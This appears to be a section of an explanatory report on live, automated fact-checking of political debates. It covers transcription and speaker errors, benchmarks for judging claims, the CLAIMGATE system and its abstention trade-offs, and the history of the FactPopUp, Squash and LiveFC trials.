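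A live checker also has to label each speaker consistently throughout a debate. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested this in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, using difficult single-microphone recordings of office meetings and dinner parties. They counted a word as wrong if the software transcribed it incorrectly or labeled its speaker inconsistently. Their own system had the lowest average error rate, 47%, and the next best had 55%. A debate with a few microphones and known participants should be much easier, and the software could learn the candidates' voices beforehand from old speeches.

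### Claims that depend on other sentences

Even in a correct transcript with correct names, a single sentence may not contain a complete claim. In the 2016 vice-presidential debate, Mike Pence said, "They want to expand it into a single-payer program." "They" were Hillary Clinton and Tim Kaine, and "it" was Obamacare, all of which Pence had named in the previous sentence. If the software loses that sentence, or takes "it" to mean something else, it will search for the wrong policy.

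A claim can be split between two speakers. If a moderator asks, "How many libraries has the city closed?" and Cole answers, "Two," Cole has made a factual claim, but a filter that checks one sentence at a time would miss it.

Irony can reverse a sentence's meaning. After a question about burglaries, Reyes might say, "Oh sure, crime has vanished." In their position paper on audio fact-checking, Chun and colleagues cite research showing that people often take sarcasm literally when they can't hear the tone of voice. A system that works from a transcript lacks that cue, so it may treat the remark as a sincere claim and tell the audience it is false.

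When speakers correct themselves, they create a timing problem for live fact-checking. Cole says, "We hired 4,000 teachers," pauses, and adds, "Sorry, 400." CLAIMGATE, for example, ends a stretch of speech at a long pause, so a claim and its correction can end up in separate stretches, and the uncorrected claim gets its own verdict. Waiting another ten seconds would catch more corrections but delay every other verdict. Chun and colleagues argue that systems should revise a verdict when the speaker corrects the claim. That works well for a written record, but someone who has already looked away from the screen won't see the revision.

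In *MAD*, Chun, Terrisse and colleagues (2025) took 600 political claims that PolitiFact had rated, half true and half false, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a short two-person conversation around each one. They then trained three language models to judge whether the check-worthy sentences were true, using the surrounding dialogue as context. The two best models judged 72.6% and 74.4% of sentences correctly. Always answering "false" would have been right about 54% of the time.

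The models read the original scripts, with no misheard words or interruptions, so these scores don't measure the errors described above. The models also had no evidence to consult and had to rely on the wording and what they had learned in training.

Some labels may also be wrong. In one dialogue, a father says a fall in unemployment is suspect because officials calculated it over two days of Thanksgiving week. His child correctly replies that the rate comes from a month-long survey of households. The dialogue is labelled "false", and if the reply has the same label, as the paper's description suggests, a model loses points for recognising that the reply is true.

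The follow-up dataset, MAD2, has 1,000 dialogues, also written by Gemini, and about ten hours of synthetic speech. The position paper counts 3,368 check-worthy claims in it. The dataset paper, *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026), tested models on only about 1,130 that met its requirements. This time the models read automatic transcripts, in which about 12% of words were wrong. The table shows how well a text model did given different amounts of the conversation. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

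| What the model reads | Available live? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | Yes | 0.746 |
| The claim and the two sentences before it | Yes | 0.779 |
| The claim, two sentences before and two after | No | 0.780 |
| The whole dialogue | No | 0.819 |

Two sentences of earlier context helped, and adding two later ones made no difference. Using the whole dialogue gave the best result, but a live system would have to delay its verdict until the later replies came in.

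In the position paper's test on MAD2, giving a model the whole dialogue also worked better than giving it only the past 15 seconds. The dialogues average only 36 seconds, so the past 15 seconds often include most of what came before a claim, and much of the gain probably came from later speech. Neither paper tested a model that could read every earlier turn but no later ones, which is the most context a live system could have. In a 90-minute debate, the earlier turns would contain far more text than in these short dialogues.

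When Chun and colleagues shuffled the other turns in the conversation, F1 with the past 15 seconds of context fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66.

Results may differ for real conversations. The two speakers in each MAD2 dialogue never talk over each other, whereas real speakers do. Gemini may also word true and false claims slightly differently, and a model can learn to spot the difference.

### Choosing which claims to check

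A speaker's voice might show which claims matter, for example through emphasis. *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data* (Ivanov, Koychev and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 48 hours of US political speech from 53 events. A sentence counted as check-worthy if human fact-checkers had checked it. Only 748 of the 34,489 sentences (about 2%) qualified.

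Each program ranked the sentences, and the researchers scored the rankings by mean average precision. This measure averages the precision at the position of each check-worthy sentence. If a ranking has two such sentences, in first and fourth place, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, for an average of 75%.

BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 37.2% using only text. The best program using only sound scored 30.0%, and the best combination of the two scored 38.2%. The other three combinations scored between 37.2% and 37.6%, so the benefit of adding sound was small and may have been chance. For Donald Trump's sentences alone, a sound model scored 34.3% and BERT 32.7%. But about 90% of the sentences in the main test were also Trump's, so the study provides little evidence of how well sound would work for other politicians. Sound didn't reliably help judge truth in MAD2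 either.

Ivanov and colleagues' labels also show how hard it is to define a selection error. In the debate with Pence, Kaine said, "The Clinton Foundation is one of the highest-rated charities in the world," and then, "It provides AIDS drugs to about 11.5 million people." Both sentences can be checked, but only the second is labeled check-worthy, because no fact-checker had taken up the first. A program that picks the first is penalized, even though many editors would defend that choice. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) uses a broader test, whether a typical member of the public might reasonably ask if the claim is true, but people will disagree about that too.

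A system can avoid choosing which claims to check by checking every one it can. LiveFC came close to this in the 2024 presidential debate, producing about one verdict every eight seconds. Among so many verdicts, a viewer would have struggled to find the few claims that PolitiFact chose to check.

Being more selective means missing some important claims. Suppose a debate has 1,000 sentences, of which 20 are important enough to check. A permissive filter catches 18 of them but also flags 10% of the other 980, so it produces 116 alerts, of which only about one in six is important. A stricter filter that flags 2% of the other sentences produces about 32 alerts but catches only 12 of the important claims. A team of editors might prefer the first filter because they can discard the unimportant alerts, but the second may be better if verdicts go straight to the screen.

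Test scores can make this trade-off look easier than it is. On MAD, the better claim detector classified 87% of sentences correctly, but 36% of the sentences in that dataset are check-worthy. In Ivanov and colleagues' recordings, the rate is only about 2%, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time. A filter also needs training on ordinary talk. The first version of CLAIMGATE's filter flagged 77% of the stretches in an unrelated lab meeting, while the version that Forcha and colleagues eventually used flagged 8.7%.

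Missed claims are harder to notice than wrong verdicts, because nothing appears on the screen. If a filter misses more of one party's false claims than the other's, the audience will get a lopsided picture even when every verdict it sees is correct.

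## Errors in judging claims within seconds

A live checker can transcribe a claim correctly and attribute it to the right speaker, yet still give the wrong verdict. It has seconds to find evidence and compare the claim with it, work that takes a professional hours. Faster computers can recover some of the accuracy lost to this time limit, but not all of it.

### What a time limit removes

Suppose Mayor Cole says that burglaries in Eastmere fell by 20% last year. A checker with a few hours would look up the police figures, notice that they cover the whole county, and search again for the city's. A live checker may have to use whatever the first search returns.

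Losing some of those searches may not matter much. On three sets of general-knowledge questions, *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) found that accuracy rose with each search up to about the third and then levelled off. A fast system might have time for three searches. But those questions all had answers that a search could find, and many political claims don't.

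Longer checks sometimes find evidence that nobody would think to search for at first. In Caulfield's overnight run, one picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview that placed their first meeting around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, an edition that was not released until June 2005. Caulfield still wanted a person to check the results.

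Language models also don't automatically work faster when they have less time. *Timely Machine* (2026) cut the time allowed for general reasoning tasks by a quarter, and models such as Qwen3-8B failed to finish within the limit. A model trained to look up its remaining time finished more of the tasks. The results could differ for fact-checking. The most useful test would have one current model judge the same claims with and without a deadline.

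A time limit also reduces how much of each source the system can read. Forcha and colleagues measured the effect of reading less with CLAIMGATE, which normally gives its language model up to 220 words from each relevant section of traffic law. When they gave it only the 75-word passage that matched the claim, serious errors rose from 5 to 15 on the same 141 claims. A statute's definitions and exceptions are often elsewhere in the section. Short passages did no harm with medical guidance, whose paragraphs make sense on their own. Official statistics are probably more like statutes in this respect, since a change in the counting method may appear in a footnote.

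Having a model summarise long sources saves time but can introduce more errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard of hallucination rates, or how often a model's summary adds claims that the source does not support. The rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models of four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google. The blog post *The future of fact checking is lies I guess* criticises the website Factually, which runs up to three searches, passes the top nine pages to a language model and publishes the output as a fact-check. In the cases the post describes, the output badly misrepresented the truth.

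Human fact-checkers can also ask questions. One could phone Cole's office to find out whether "last year" meant the calendar year or the twelve months before the debate. A live system has to guess, and if the two readings lead to different verdicts, it should show both verdicts or none.

Finally, the evidence needed to judge a claim may not exist yet. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. In April 2020 Facebook removed posts repeating it, but it allowed the same claim again in May 2021, after the idea of a laboratory leak began to attract serious attention.

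To measure the effect of later evidence, Lu and Setiawan worked out when the evidence pages in AVeriTeC, the benchmark of real claims, were published. They then had a model, Qwen3-14B, judge 2,513 true or false claims twice. It got 78.2% right using only pages they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% using all the pages. The gap was 9.0 percentage points for the 54% of claims where they found no datable earlier evidence, and 3.1 points for the rest. Some of the excluded pages may have predated the claims, so the true effect of hindsight could be smaller.

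The answer key in *LiveFact* (2026) can label a claim "ambiguous" until confirming evidence appears, even if the claim turns out to be real. By that standard, a live checker is right to answer "not covered" about a claim that is confirmed only a week later.

### Easy claims and hard ones

Models do best on claims with a precise meaning and a settled public record. "The council voted to close two libraries in 2024" specifies an event, a number and a date, and can be checked against one set of minutes. But models make mistakes even when they have the right document. *GauntletScore* reports that its own system scored 79.5 out of 100, about level with the best published result, on a public leaderboard for checking claims against a supplied document.

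When models have to find the evidence themselves, search matters most. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) turned Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, into nearly 16,000 separate claims about politics and finance. They tested models on the 3,578 most recent claims. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

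| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |

On average, more reasoning without evidence slightly lowered Gemini's score, but search raised the scores of all three models. Scores varied widely by subject and language. With search, GPT-5-nano scored 83.6 on financial claims in Japanese and 59.5 on those in French.

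The models would probably score lower in a live debate, because they made these searches months after the claims had spread, when corrections were already online. Grok also cited an average of 21.9 pages per claim, which might take too long live. On the other hand, none of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Memorised training data also helps a model judge old claims. Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B on 2,554 claims without any evidence, then repeated the test with the names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training data predates nearly all the claims, showed no such fall, so Qwen had apparently relied on memorised outcomes. Overall accuracy dropped by only about three points, because most of the claims were false and Qwen answered "false" more often when the details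 were replaced. Such memory could help a live checker judge a claim about a 1991 Senate vote, but not one about an announcement made the same morning.

That makes new events hard to judge, and chatbots have had mixed results in tests on recent news. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news, and they repeated the falsehoods more than 28% of the time. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published articles on them. A model therefore may not use a correction even after it has been published.

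Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports better results from the same month, with popular chatbots mostly debunking the falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Many of these narratives had been around for months, so there had been time for corrections. The AI summaries above search results did worse. They may better indicate how a live checker would perform, because they have to appear almost at once.

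Disputed statistics cause a different problem, which waiting doesn't solve. Police records might show that burglaries in Eastmere fell by 20%, while a survey of residents shows no change because fewer victims now call the police. A system that finds only the records will support Cole, and one that finds only the survey will contradict him. A system should report that the evidence conflicts, but current systems are bad at this. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, note that in the second public competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

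People don't always agree on the right verdict either. When Singh and colleagues had their own judges check a sample of claims, the judges agreed with the labels taken from Community Notes 90.3% of the time. Some disagreements were over contested legal or historical questions, such as the status of Kashmir.

Some literally true statements are misleading. If Eastmere had 100 burglaries three years ago, 300 the year after and 240 last year, Cole's 20% fall is correct, but burglaries are still 2.4 times what they were three years ago. To warn viewers, a system would have to look up earlier years that nobody had mentioned. Singh and colleagues' benchmark has only true and false labels, so it can't measure how well models spot statements that are true but misleading. One AI checker in *Fact-check?* (2026) has instructions to give two judgements, one on whether the central claim is true and a stricter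 one that may be "mixed" if the framing is materially misleading. A live display could show both, but viewers would need longer to read it.

### A narrow test: CLAIMGATE

CLAIMGATE avoids many of these difficulties by checking claims only against a fixed set of rules, so it shows what a small model can do in about two seconds under favourable conditions. For traffic stops, the set contains 5,742 subsections from the 2026 versions of Florida and Texas law and 22 summaries of federal court rulings.

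When a stretch of speech passes the claim filter, the software retrieves the five most relevant sections. If none is similar enough to the claim, it stops there. Otherwise Qwen2.5-7B, a language model small enough for a consumer graphics card, fills in four fields in a fixed order:

1. It restates the claim as a plain rule, keeping every "not", "only" and number.
2. It picks one of the five retrieved rules, or none.
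3. It quotes the words of that rule that decide the matter.
4. It marks the claim and the rule as the same, different or unrelated.

Ordinary code then turns "same" into "supported", "different" into "contradicted" and "unrelated" into "not covered". The model can choose only from the five rules it is given, so it can't cite an invented law. If it picks none, the verdict is "not covered".

Restating the claim helps mostly with negatives. Suppose a driver says, "You can't park next to a hydrant," and the law prohibits parking there. A model that has to give a verdict directly may call the claim contradicted because of the words "can't" and "prohibits". Writing out both rules first makes it clear that they match. When Forcha and colleagues asked for the verdict directly, 10 of the 13 serious errors were true claims called false, and most of these contained a word such as "can't" or "only".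 The four-step method judged 11 of those 13 claims correctly.

On 141 claims that Forcha and colleagues had not used to develop the system, the full version was 80.1% accurate and made 5 serious errors. Without the legal texts, the same model was 59.6% accurate and made 20 serious errors. The researchers report that the median verdict came 1.86 seconds after a speech window closed, and nine in ten came within 2.53 seconds. The language model accounted for nearly all of that time.

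The remaining serious errors occurred even though the sources were short and clear. The system labelled "the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30" as supported while quoting a rule that sets the limit at 15. Forcha and colleagues suggest that a simple comparison of the two numbers would have caught this. In another case, the system labelled a claim about arrests for seatbelt offences as supported, citing a court ruling that held the opposite.

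The first claim filter flagged 77% of an unrelated lab meeting as claims because its only training examples of speech without claims came from traffic stops. Adding 1,000 snippets of everyday conversation and 400 off-topic statements, along with a relevance check, cut this to 8.7%. The improved filter still passed 112 of 117 real claims. The filter matters because the language model will judge almost anything it receives. When the researchers bypassed the filter, the model judged the phrase "license and registration please" to be supported.

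The team also tested the design outside traffic law, on 148 claims about allergies checked against US government guidance. The system judged 87.8% of them correctly and made 5 serious errors, compared with 20 when it ran without the guidance. Most of those 20 were true statements of recent advice that the model labelled false, such as the 2023 change to guidance on flu vaccination for people allergic to eggs. The claim filter recognised only 57% of the allergy claims, so a new subject needs a new filter.

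The main weakness of these results is that Forcha and colleagues wrote the labelled claims themselves. Such claims are cleaner than real speech and may leave out the kinds of claims the system handles badly. The researchers also ran live microphone sessions but had no labels to score them against. There, the software mistranscribed speech from a camera microphone, producing phrases such as "drink white driving", and these errors caused more trouble than the language model did.

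### Fresh claims and professional fact-checkers

Arya and colleagues tested a harder case with RealTiCheck, which searches the open web for news about a claim and checks whether the evidence supports it. It reached a macro F1 of 0.81 on benchmark datasets. Limiting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro F1 by 5.9%, limiting it to relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

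RealTiCheck also lets users set how much of the evidence must support a claim before the system accepts it, so it can be stricter than a majority vote. In the benchmark tests, such a threshold often beat majority voting, the method LiveFC uses.

Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with theirs. This comparison is fairer than most benchmarks because the professionals used the evidence available at the time. With a 75% threshold, RealTiCheck's precision on the "supported" verdict was 0.88, so the professionals did not judge about one in eight of the claims it accepted to be supported. With a 25% threshold, it accepted more claims, and its F1 for that verdict was 0.83.

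The professionals sometimes disagreed. On claims where they were unanimous, the system's F1 was 0.87. Some of its apparent errors are therefore on claims that experts also dispute, where no system could match every expert.

These scores are for the "supported" verdict, so they don't show how often the system would wrongly flag a true claim, an important number for live use. Arya and colleagues designed RealTiCheck for decisions within hours, but a debate allows far less time.

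### How errors add up

A live system depends on several steps in a row, so its overall accuracy can be much lower than that of any one step. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose transcription is good enough for 95% of claims, the system identifies the claim and its speaker correctly 95% of the time, it finds the right evidence 90% of the time and it judges that evidence correctly 85% of the time. If errors at each step are independent, the share of claims that pass through all four without an error is:

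$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \approx 0.69$$

If errors at each step were independent, about 31% of claims would have at least one, though the weakest step fails only 15% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a shouted exchange can produce a bad transcript, the wrong speaker and a useless search all at once. The share of claims with no errors would be 85% if the errors overlapped as much as possible and 65% if they never overlapped. A system can also reach the right verdict by luck after a mistake, especially when there are only two possible labels.

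Pavlíček and colleagues studied where fact-checking errors arise and found that a single search of a prepared collection returned all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The remaining errors came after the search, so better retrieval could hardly have helped. Retrieval may cause a larger share of errors on the open web, where searches often miss the best source.

As a second illustration of what a given accuracy means for viewers, suppose speakers make 100 checkable claims, 30 of them false, and a system correctly judges 85% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones.

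| | Flagged as false | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 25.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
| True claims | 10.5 | 59.5 | 70 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The system flags 36 claims, and 10.5 of those flags (29%) are wrong. A viewer who has heard that the system is 85% accurate might expect only 15% of its flags to be wrong. Raising accuracy to 95% on both kinds of claim would reduce the share of wrong flags to 11%.

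Real systems may not be equally accurate on true and false claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a GPT model to rate how misleading claims were and compared the ratings with PolitiFact's verdicts. The resulting classifier caught 92% of false or mostly false claims but correctly passed only 52% of true or mostly true ones. At those rates, the 100 claims above would produce about 61 flags, 55% of them wrong. The classifier was not built for live checking, and the sample included only 201 claims that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true. Still, a system trained or tuned mainly on falsehoods could easily behave this way in a debate.

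Other kinds of checking have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot faulty academic citations, concludes that the models are worth using mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the flags.

### When to give no verdict

A system can reduce wrong flags by withholding verdicts when its confidence is low. Suppose it judges 100 claims and gets 15 wrong. If it withholds the 25 verdicts with the lowest confidence, and 10 of those are wrong, then 5 of the remaining 75 are wrong. The error rate falls from 15% to about 7%, but 15 correct verdicts are also withheld. This works only if the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, withholding 25 verdicts would leave the error rate at about 15%.

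CLAIMGATE's results show the trade-off on real output. In this table, coverage is the share of the 141 claims judged "supported" or "contradicted", and the last column is the share of those verdicts that were serious errors.

| Version | Coverage | Accuracy | Serious errors | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72% | 80.1% | 5 | 4.9% |
| Direct verdict | 77% | 78.7% | 13 | 12.0% |
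| Ten rules instead of five | 82% | 85.1% | 10 | 8.6% |
| Larger model (14B) | 82% | 83.0% | 13 | 11.2% |
| No legal texts | 68% | 59.6% | 20 | 20.8% |

The full system withheld a verdict on 39 claims. This was correct for 16, which the legal texts did not cover, but the other 23 had a clear answer. For 13 of those 23, the system had failed to retrieve the right rule, so withholding a verdict was its safest option.

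The larger model, with about twice as many parameters, was more accurate overall but made more of the serious errors. It avoided all five that the smaller model made but made 13 others, mostly by comparing wording too strictly. For example, it rejected a correct statement of Florida's drink-driving limit because the law used a different phrase for the same figure. The test had only 141 claims, so the difference in serious errors could be due to chance, and Forcha and colleagues had not adjusted the instructions for the larger model. It took 15 seconds per claim on their hardware, which would be slow for a conversation.

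The version without legal texts gave the fewest verdicts and was wrong most often. Giving few verdicts therefore doesn't prove that a system is cautious, because a badly informed system can withhold correct verdicts and give incorrect ones.

Larger models can also abstain too much. Pavlíček and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same prepared evidence for 300 claims. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 correctly, while one from the same family with 27 billion judged only 156 correctly. The larger models declined to decide far more often, and they were no more accurate when they did decide.

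The same study tested a procedure in which two models propose quotations for and against the claim, another audits them, and program code derives a verdict from the quotations that pass. The procedure abstained on almost half the claims, yet only 77% to 81% of the verdicts it gave were correct. Asking the small model five times and taking the majority answer did better overall, judging 196 claims correctly. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, the procedures still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, when they should have abstained.

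Popular chatbots have moved towards answering more questions, but a larger share of their answers are false. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of its tests in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to the audit summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The share of responses that were neither false nor refusals therefore rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%.

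A tool can also word its verdicts cautiously. Veracity, a Canadian tool that senators and their staff can use, gives a score from 0% to 100% with its sources. It avoids calling any claim "completely false" and may instead describe it as unverified or probably inaccurate, according to IVADO's *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026). The score can vary slightly when someone submits the same claim twice, so small differences mean little. Cautious wording suits people who have time to open the sources, but viewers of a live debate may take "probably inaccurate" to mean much the same as "false".

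How cautious a system should be depends on what happens after a mistake. Forcha and colleagues suggest a training tool could accept more serious errors to catch more false claims, but a tool for drivers or patients should not. An editor's private screen in a newsroom is closer to the training tool, because the editor can discard a bad verdict before anyone else sees it. With a public screen, nobody can discard a bad verdict before the audience sees it, and a false flag may also affect what speakers are willing to say.

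## Trials in debates and speeches

On 19 October 2016, more than 380 volunteers watched a US presidential debate to test FactPopUp, a Chrome extension that showed fact-checks over the video while the candidates were talking. Gautam Hathi, a student, had built it at the Duke Reporters' Lab. Aaron Sharockman, an editor at PolitiFact, chose every verdict himself by listening to the debate and tweeting links to fact-checks the site had already published. The extension turned each tweet into a notification. Viewers saw 29 of them, as Adair reported in *Lessons from our first experiment with pop-up fact-checking* (2016). One read, "Trump said Clinton would double taxes for Americans. False."

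The pop-ups seemed very quick, partly because Sharockman was fast and partly because the NBC video stream ran slightly late. A broadcaster could delay the stream on purpose to get the same effect. If the stream runs 30 seconds behind the debate and an editor needs 35 seconds to find a fact-check, the viewer waits only five seconds.

Most of the problems were with the display. On Macs, the notifications appeared in the upper right of the screen, where they sometimes covered Hillary Clinton's face when NBC showed the candidates side by side. The type was small, messages were limited to about 80 characters, and users needed a Twitter account to see them. The Duke Reporters' Lab scheduled a second test for President Trump's address to Congress on 28 February 2017, and found that morning that some users were seeing a black window on the livestream page.

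Adair reported no wrong verdicts from the first test, but he described no systematic check for them. A human editor who matches a politician's statement to an article from the editor's own site is unlikely to make the kind of mistake that software made three years later.

### Squash

The Duke team built Squash to do Sharockman's job automatically. Google Cloud turned short audio clips into text, ClaimBuster removed sentences that did not look like factual claims, and Squash matched the rest against published fact-checks.

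*Data & Technology for Fact-Checking* (Ahlawat, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a poster by Duke students on the project, shows how many sentences from Trump's 2018 State of the Union address remained after each step. Google transcribed 370 of the 395 sentences well. ClaimBuster passed 199 as candidate claims, and Squash found matches for 30 of those in a database of more than 19,000 fact-checks. The other 85% of candidate claims had no match, even though Trump was the most heavily fact-checked politician in the country.

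The first live test came on 5 February 2019, during Trump's next State of the Union address, when the team ran two products. FactStream, a phone app that delivered verdicts written by human fact-checkers, sent users two "quick takes" from Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post. It crashed under heavy traffic ten minutes into the speech, and the team couldn't restore the live service. Squash kept running and, according to *During State of the Union, a failure…and a glimpse of Squash* (Adair, 2019), produced 20 pop-ups, six of which were "in the ballpark".

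By that count, 14 of the 20 pop-ups had little to do with what Trump had just said. The test was internal, as reported in EdScoop's *Duke U. pits fact-checking apps against Trump's State of the Union speech* (2019), so the pop-ups misled no member of the public. Adair was still delighted, because he had hoped only that the speech would trigger some pop-ups, even bad ones.

The matches varied a great deal in quality:

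| What Trump said | Fact-check that Squash found | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| More people are working now than at any time in US history | FactCheck.org on a nearly identical statement: lacks context | Good |
| Nearly 5 million Americans have come off food stamps | PolitiFact, from August 2018, on a figure of almost 3.9 million: close | Uncertain |
| "Members of Congress, the state of our Union is strong" | PolitiFact on undocumented immigrants picking the strawberries that members of Congress eat: half true | Poor |
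| Fifty years ago, pilots flew to the moon | Washington Post on the time it takes to get a road permit | Poor |

The food stamps match is the most troublesome of these because viewers could easily mistake it for a check of the sentence Trump had just spoken, whereas nobody would take the strawberry verdict seriously. PolitiFact had approved a figure from six months earlier, and Trump's new one was about a quarter higher. A viewer who saw "close" on the screen could not have known whether the number had really risen that much.

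The strawberry match also resulted from two errors. ClaimBuster should have dropped the statement that the union is strong, because it can't be tested against evidence. The matching program then paired it with a fact-check that happened to contain the words "Members of Congress". Christopher Guess, who built much of Squash, and Erica Ryan, who analysed its tests, suspected that the program often gave too much weight to a single word or number. The moon landing and the road permit, for instance, had the word "years" in common.

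Two months after the speech, the project reported a much better figure. Bass Connections' *Data and Technology for Fact-checking (2018-2019)*, a page from the Duke programme that supported the students, reports "65-80% accuracy" for the version current at the time and concludes that people still need to curate the results. The students' poster gives this figure for the claim-matching step alone, so it excludes errors elsewhere in the system, such as misheard words and badly chosen sentences.

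The 65–80% accuracy figure is also hard to reconcile with the live test, where 30% of the pop-ups were roughly right. Squash may have improved in between. The team may also have counted the times when it correctly showed nothing, which would raise the figure without improving the pop-ups. Neither the page nor the poster defines "accuracy" or describes the test, so the count from the live speech is more useful, though small. Even if 65–80% of the 30 matches in the 2018 address were correct, viewers would have received a relevant fact-check for only 20 to 24 of its 199 candidate claims.

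#### Misheard speech and a human filter

The team tried Squash again at the party conventions of August 2020. Tom Vilsack, a former governor of Iowa, told the Democrats about "the powerful storm that swept through Iowa last week" and its toll on farmers. Adair later recalled that Google's software transcribed the storm as "armpit sweat". Such an absurd error is less harmful than a misheard number.

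By then the team had stopped letting Squash choose matches on its own. Guess built a tool called Gardener, which showed an editor three possible matches for each claim. The editor could put one on the screen or reject all three. Adair wrote that this helped a lot, but that people would have to manage what appeared on the screen until the matching improved.

Gardener could remove bad matches but not supply missing ones. At the time of the conventions, the ClaimReview database held about 60,000 fact-checks, and Guess told Poynter that only about a third were relevant to American politics. When Squash found only two matches in over an hour of President Biden's news conference, Guess said the software was working properly but wasn't finding close matches.

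Squash worked best at national debates and conventions, where several organisations had been checking the same few people for months. Ryan and Guess estimated that it needed dozens of fact-checks on each candidate, across many subjects. Few candidates for state or local office have that many, so the team couldn't use Squash at their events. This seriously limits any system that depends on old verdicts, because local debates are also where professional fact-checkers are scarcest.

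Guess thought matching would improve if software first sorted both the claim and the fact-checks by subject, so that a sentence about space travel couldn't match an article about roads, but he never got to test this at scale. He expected that even a better algorithm would still need an editor. In a 2021 talk that Poynter (2021) covered, he said machine-learning researchers would consider 90% accuracy excellent, but in politics one wrong match in ten "fuels the flames even further".

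At the same talk, Adair proposed a contest he called the "Aaron Sharockman challenge". Squash and a team of human fact-checkers would listen to the same debate and compete to find the right fact-checks faster and more accurately. The contest would have been a better test than any the project reported, because it would have counted the claims Squash missed as well as the pop-ups it got wrong.

#### Fifteen seconds on the screen

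Adair had expected the display to be the simplest part of the project, but it became one of the hardest. Some fact-check summaries were long, so Guess kept each one on screen for 15 seconds. In that time a candidate could make two more factual claims, or the other candidate could start talking. If Biden and Trump had both just spoken about immigration, a meter reading "False" could seem to refer to either of them.

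A viewer can come away believing that the wrong candidate lied even when the transcript, the match and the original fact-check are all correct. Accuracy scores don't measure this kind of error. Showing the verdict for less time would reduce the confusion but give people less chance to read it.

The "Related fact-check" label also caused trouble. When Jessica Mahone and two students tested designs on potential users, people needed constant reminders of what the label meant. Mahone (2020), in *Pop-up fact-checking moves online*, describes one popular solution, a small box that appeared when the user pointed at the label, explaining that the fact-check was about an earlier claim.

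Such explanations didn't fit on a television screen, where the team had been working with a strip 1,740 pixels wide and 90 high. Nor did the other things people asked for in interviews. Most often they wanted the full article, though some wanted to know whether other fact-checkers had reached the same conclusion, or to pause the video. So the team moved Squash to the web. In an initial survey, about three-quarters of respondents preferred the fact-checks below the video instead of beside it. The surveys were small, with 100 respondents in all, and measured only preferences, not what viewers would understand or believe during a real debate.

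Mahone also asked what happens when a politician says something true and the closest fact-check is about a false version of the same claim. The team hadn't answered this question. Suppose a senator used to say that a bill would cost $4 billion, which was wrong, and now gives the correct figure of $2 billion. Squash might show "False" seconds later. A careful reader would notice the word "related", but the senator would still have to deal with a public "False" label.

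After four years, Adair called Squash a remarkable success that wasn't "quite ready for prime time". The display problem remains for any system that puts verdicts over live video, though newer speech recognisers and evidence searches have since eased Squash's other problems.

### LiveFC and the first presidential debate of 2024

LiveFC, the search-based system from V and Setty, had the opposite problem to Squash. When they ran it on the first debate between Biden and Trump in June 2024, it gave verdicts on 691 claims:

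| Speaker | Supported | Disputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 147 | 205 | 352 |
| Biden | 169 | 170 | 339 |

The results appeared on a web page, next to the video and a running transcript, with the evidence for each verdict underneath. V and Setty presented this as a case study and did not report how many people watched it or what they thought of it. They also said the system worked within seconds, but gave no measured delay for the debate.

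V and Setty then compared LiveFC with PolitiFact, which had checked 30 claims from the same debate, and found that LiveFC had picked out all 30. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that flags nearly everything will rarely miss a claim that a fact-checker chooses. They acknowledged that some of the other claims LiveFC picked out were trivial and said they removed these afterwards.

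V and Setty had a language model sort the claims into seven subjects, such as defence, immigration and the economy. It placed 355 claims in those subjects and the remaining 336, or 49%, under "other". They had told the model to choose "other" in uncertain cases, so some of these may have been important claims that were hard to classify. But many were probably minor, since about half the claims in a presidential debate fell outside all the main subjects.

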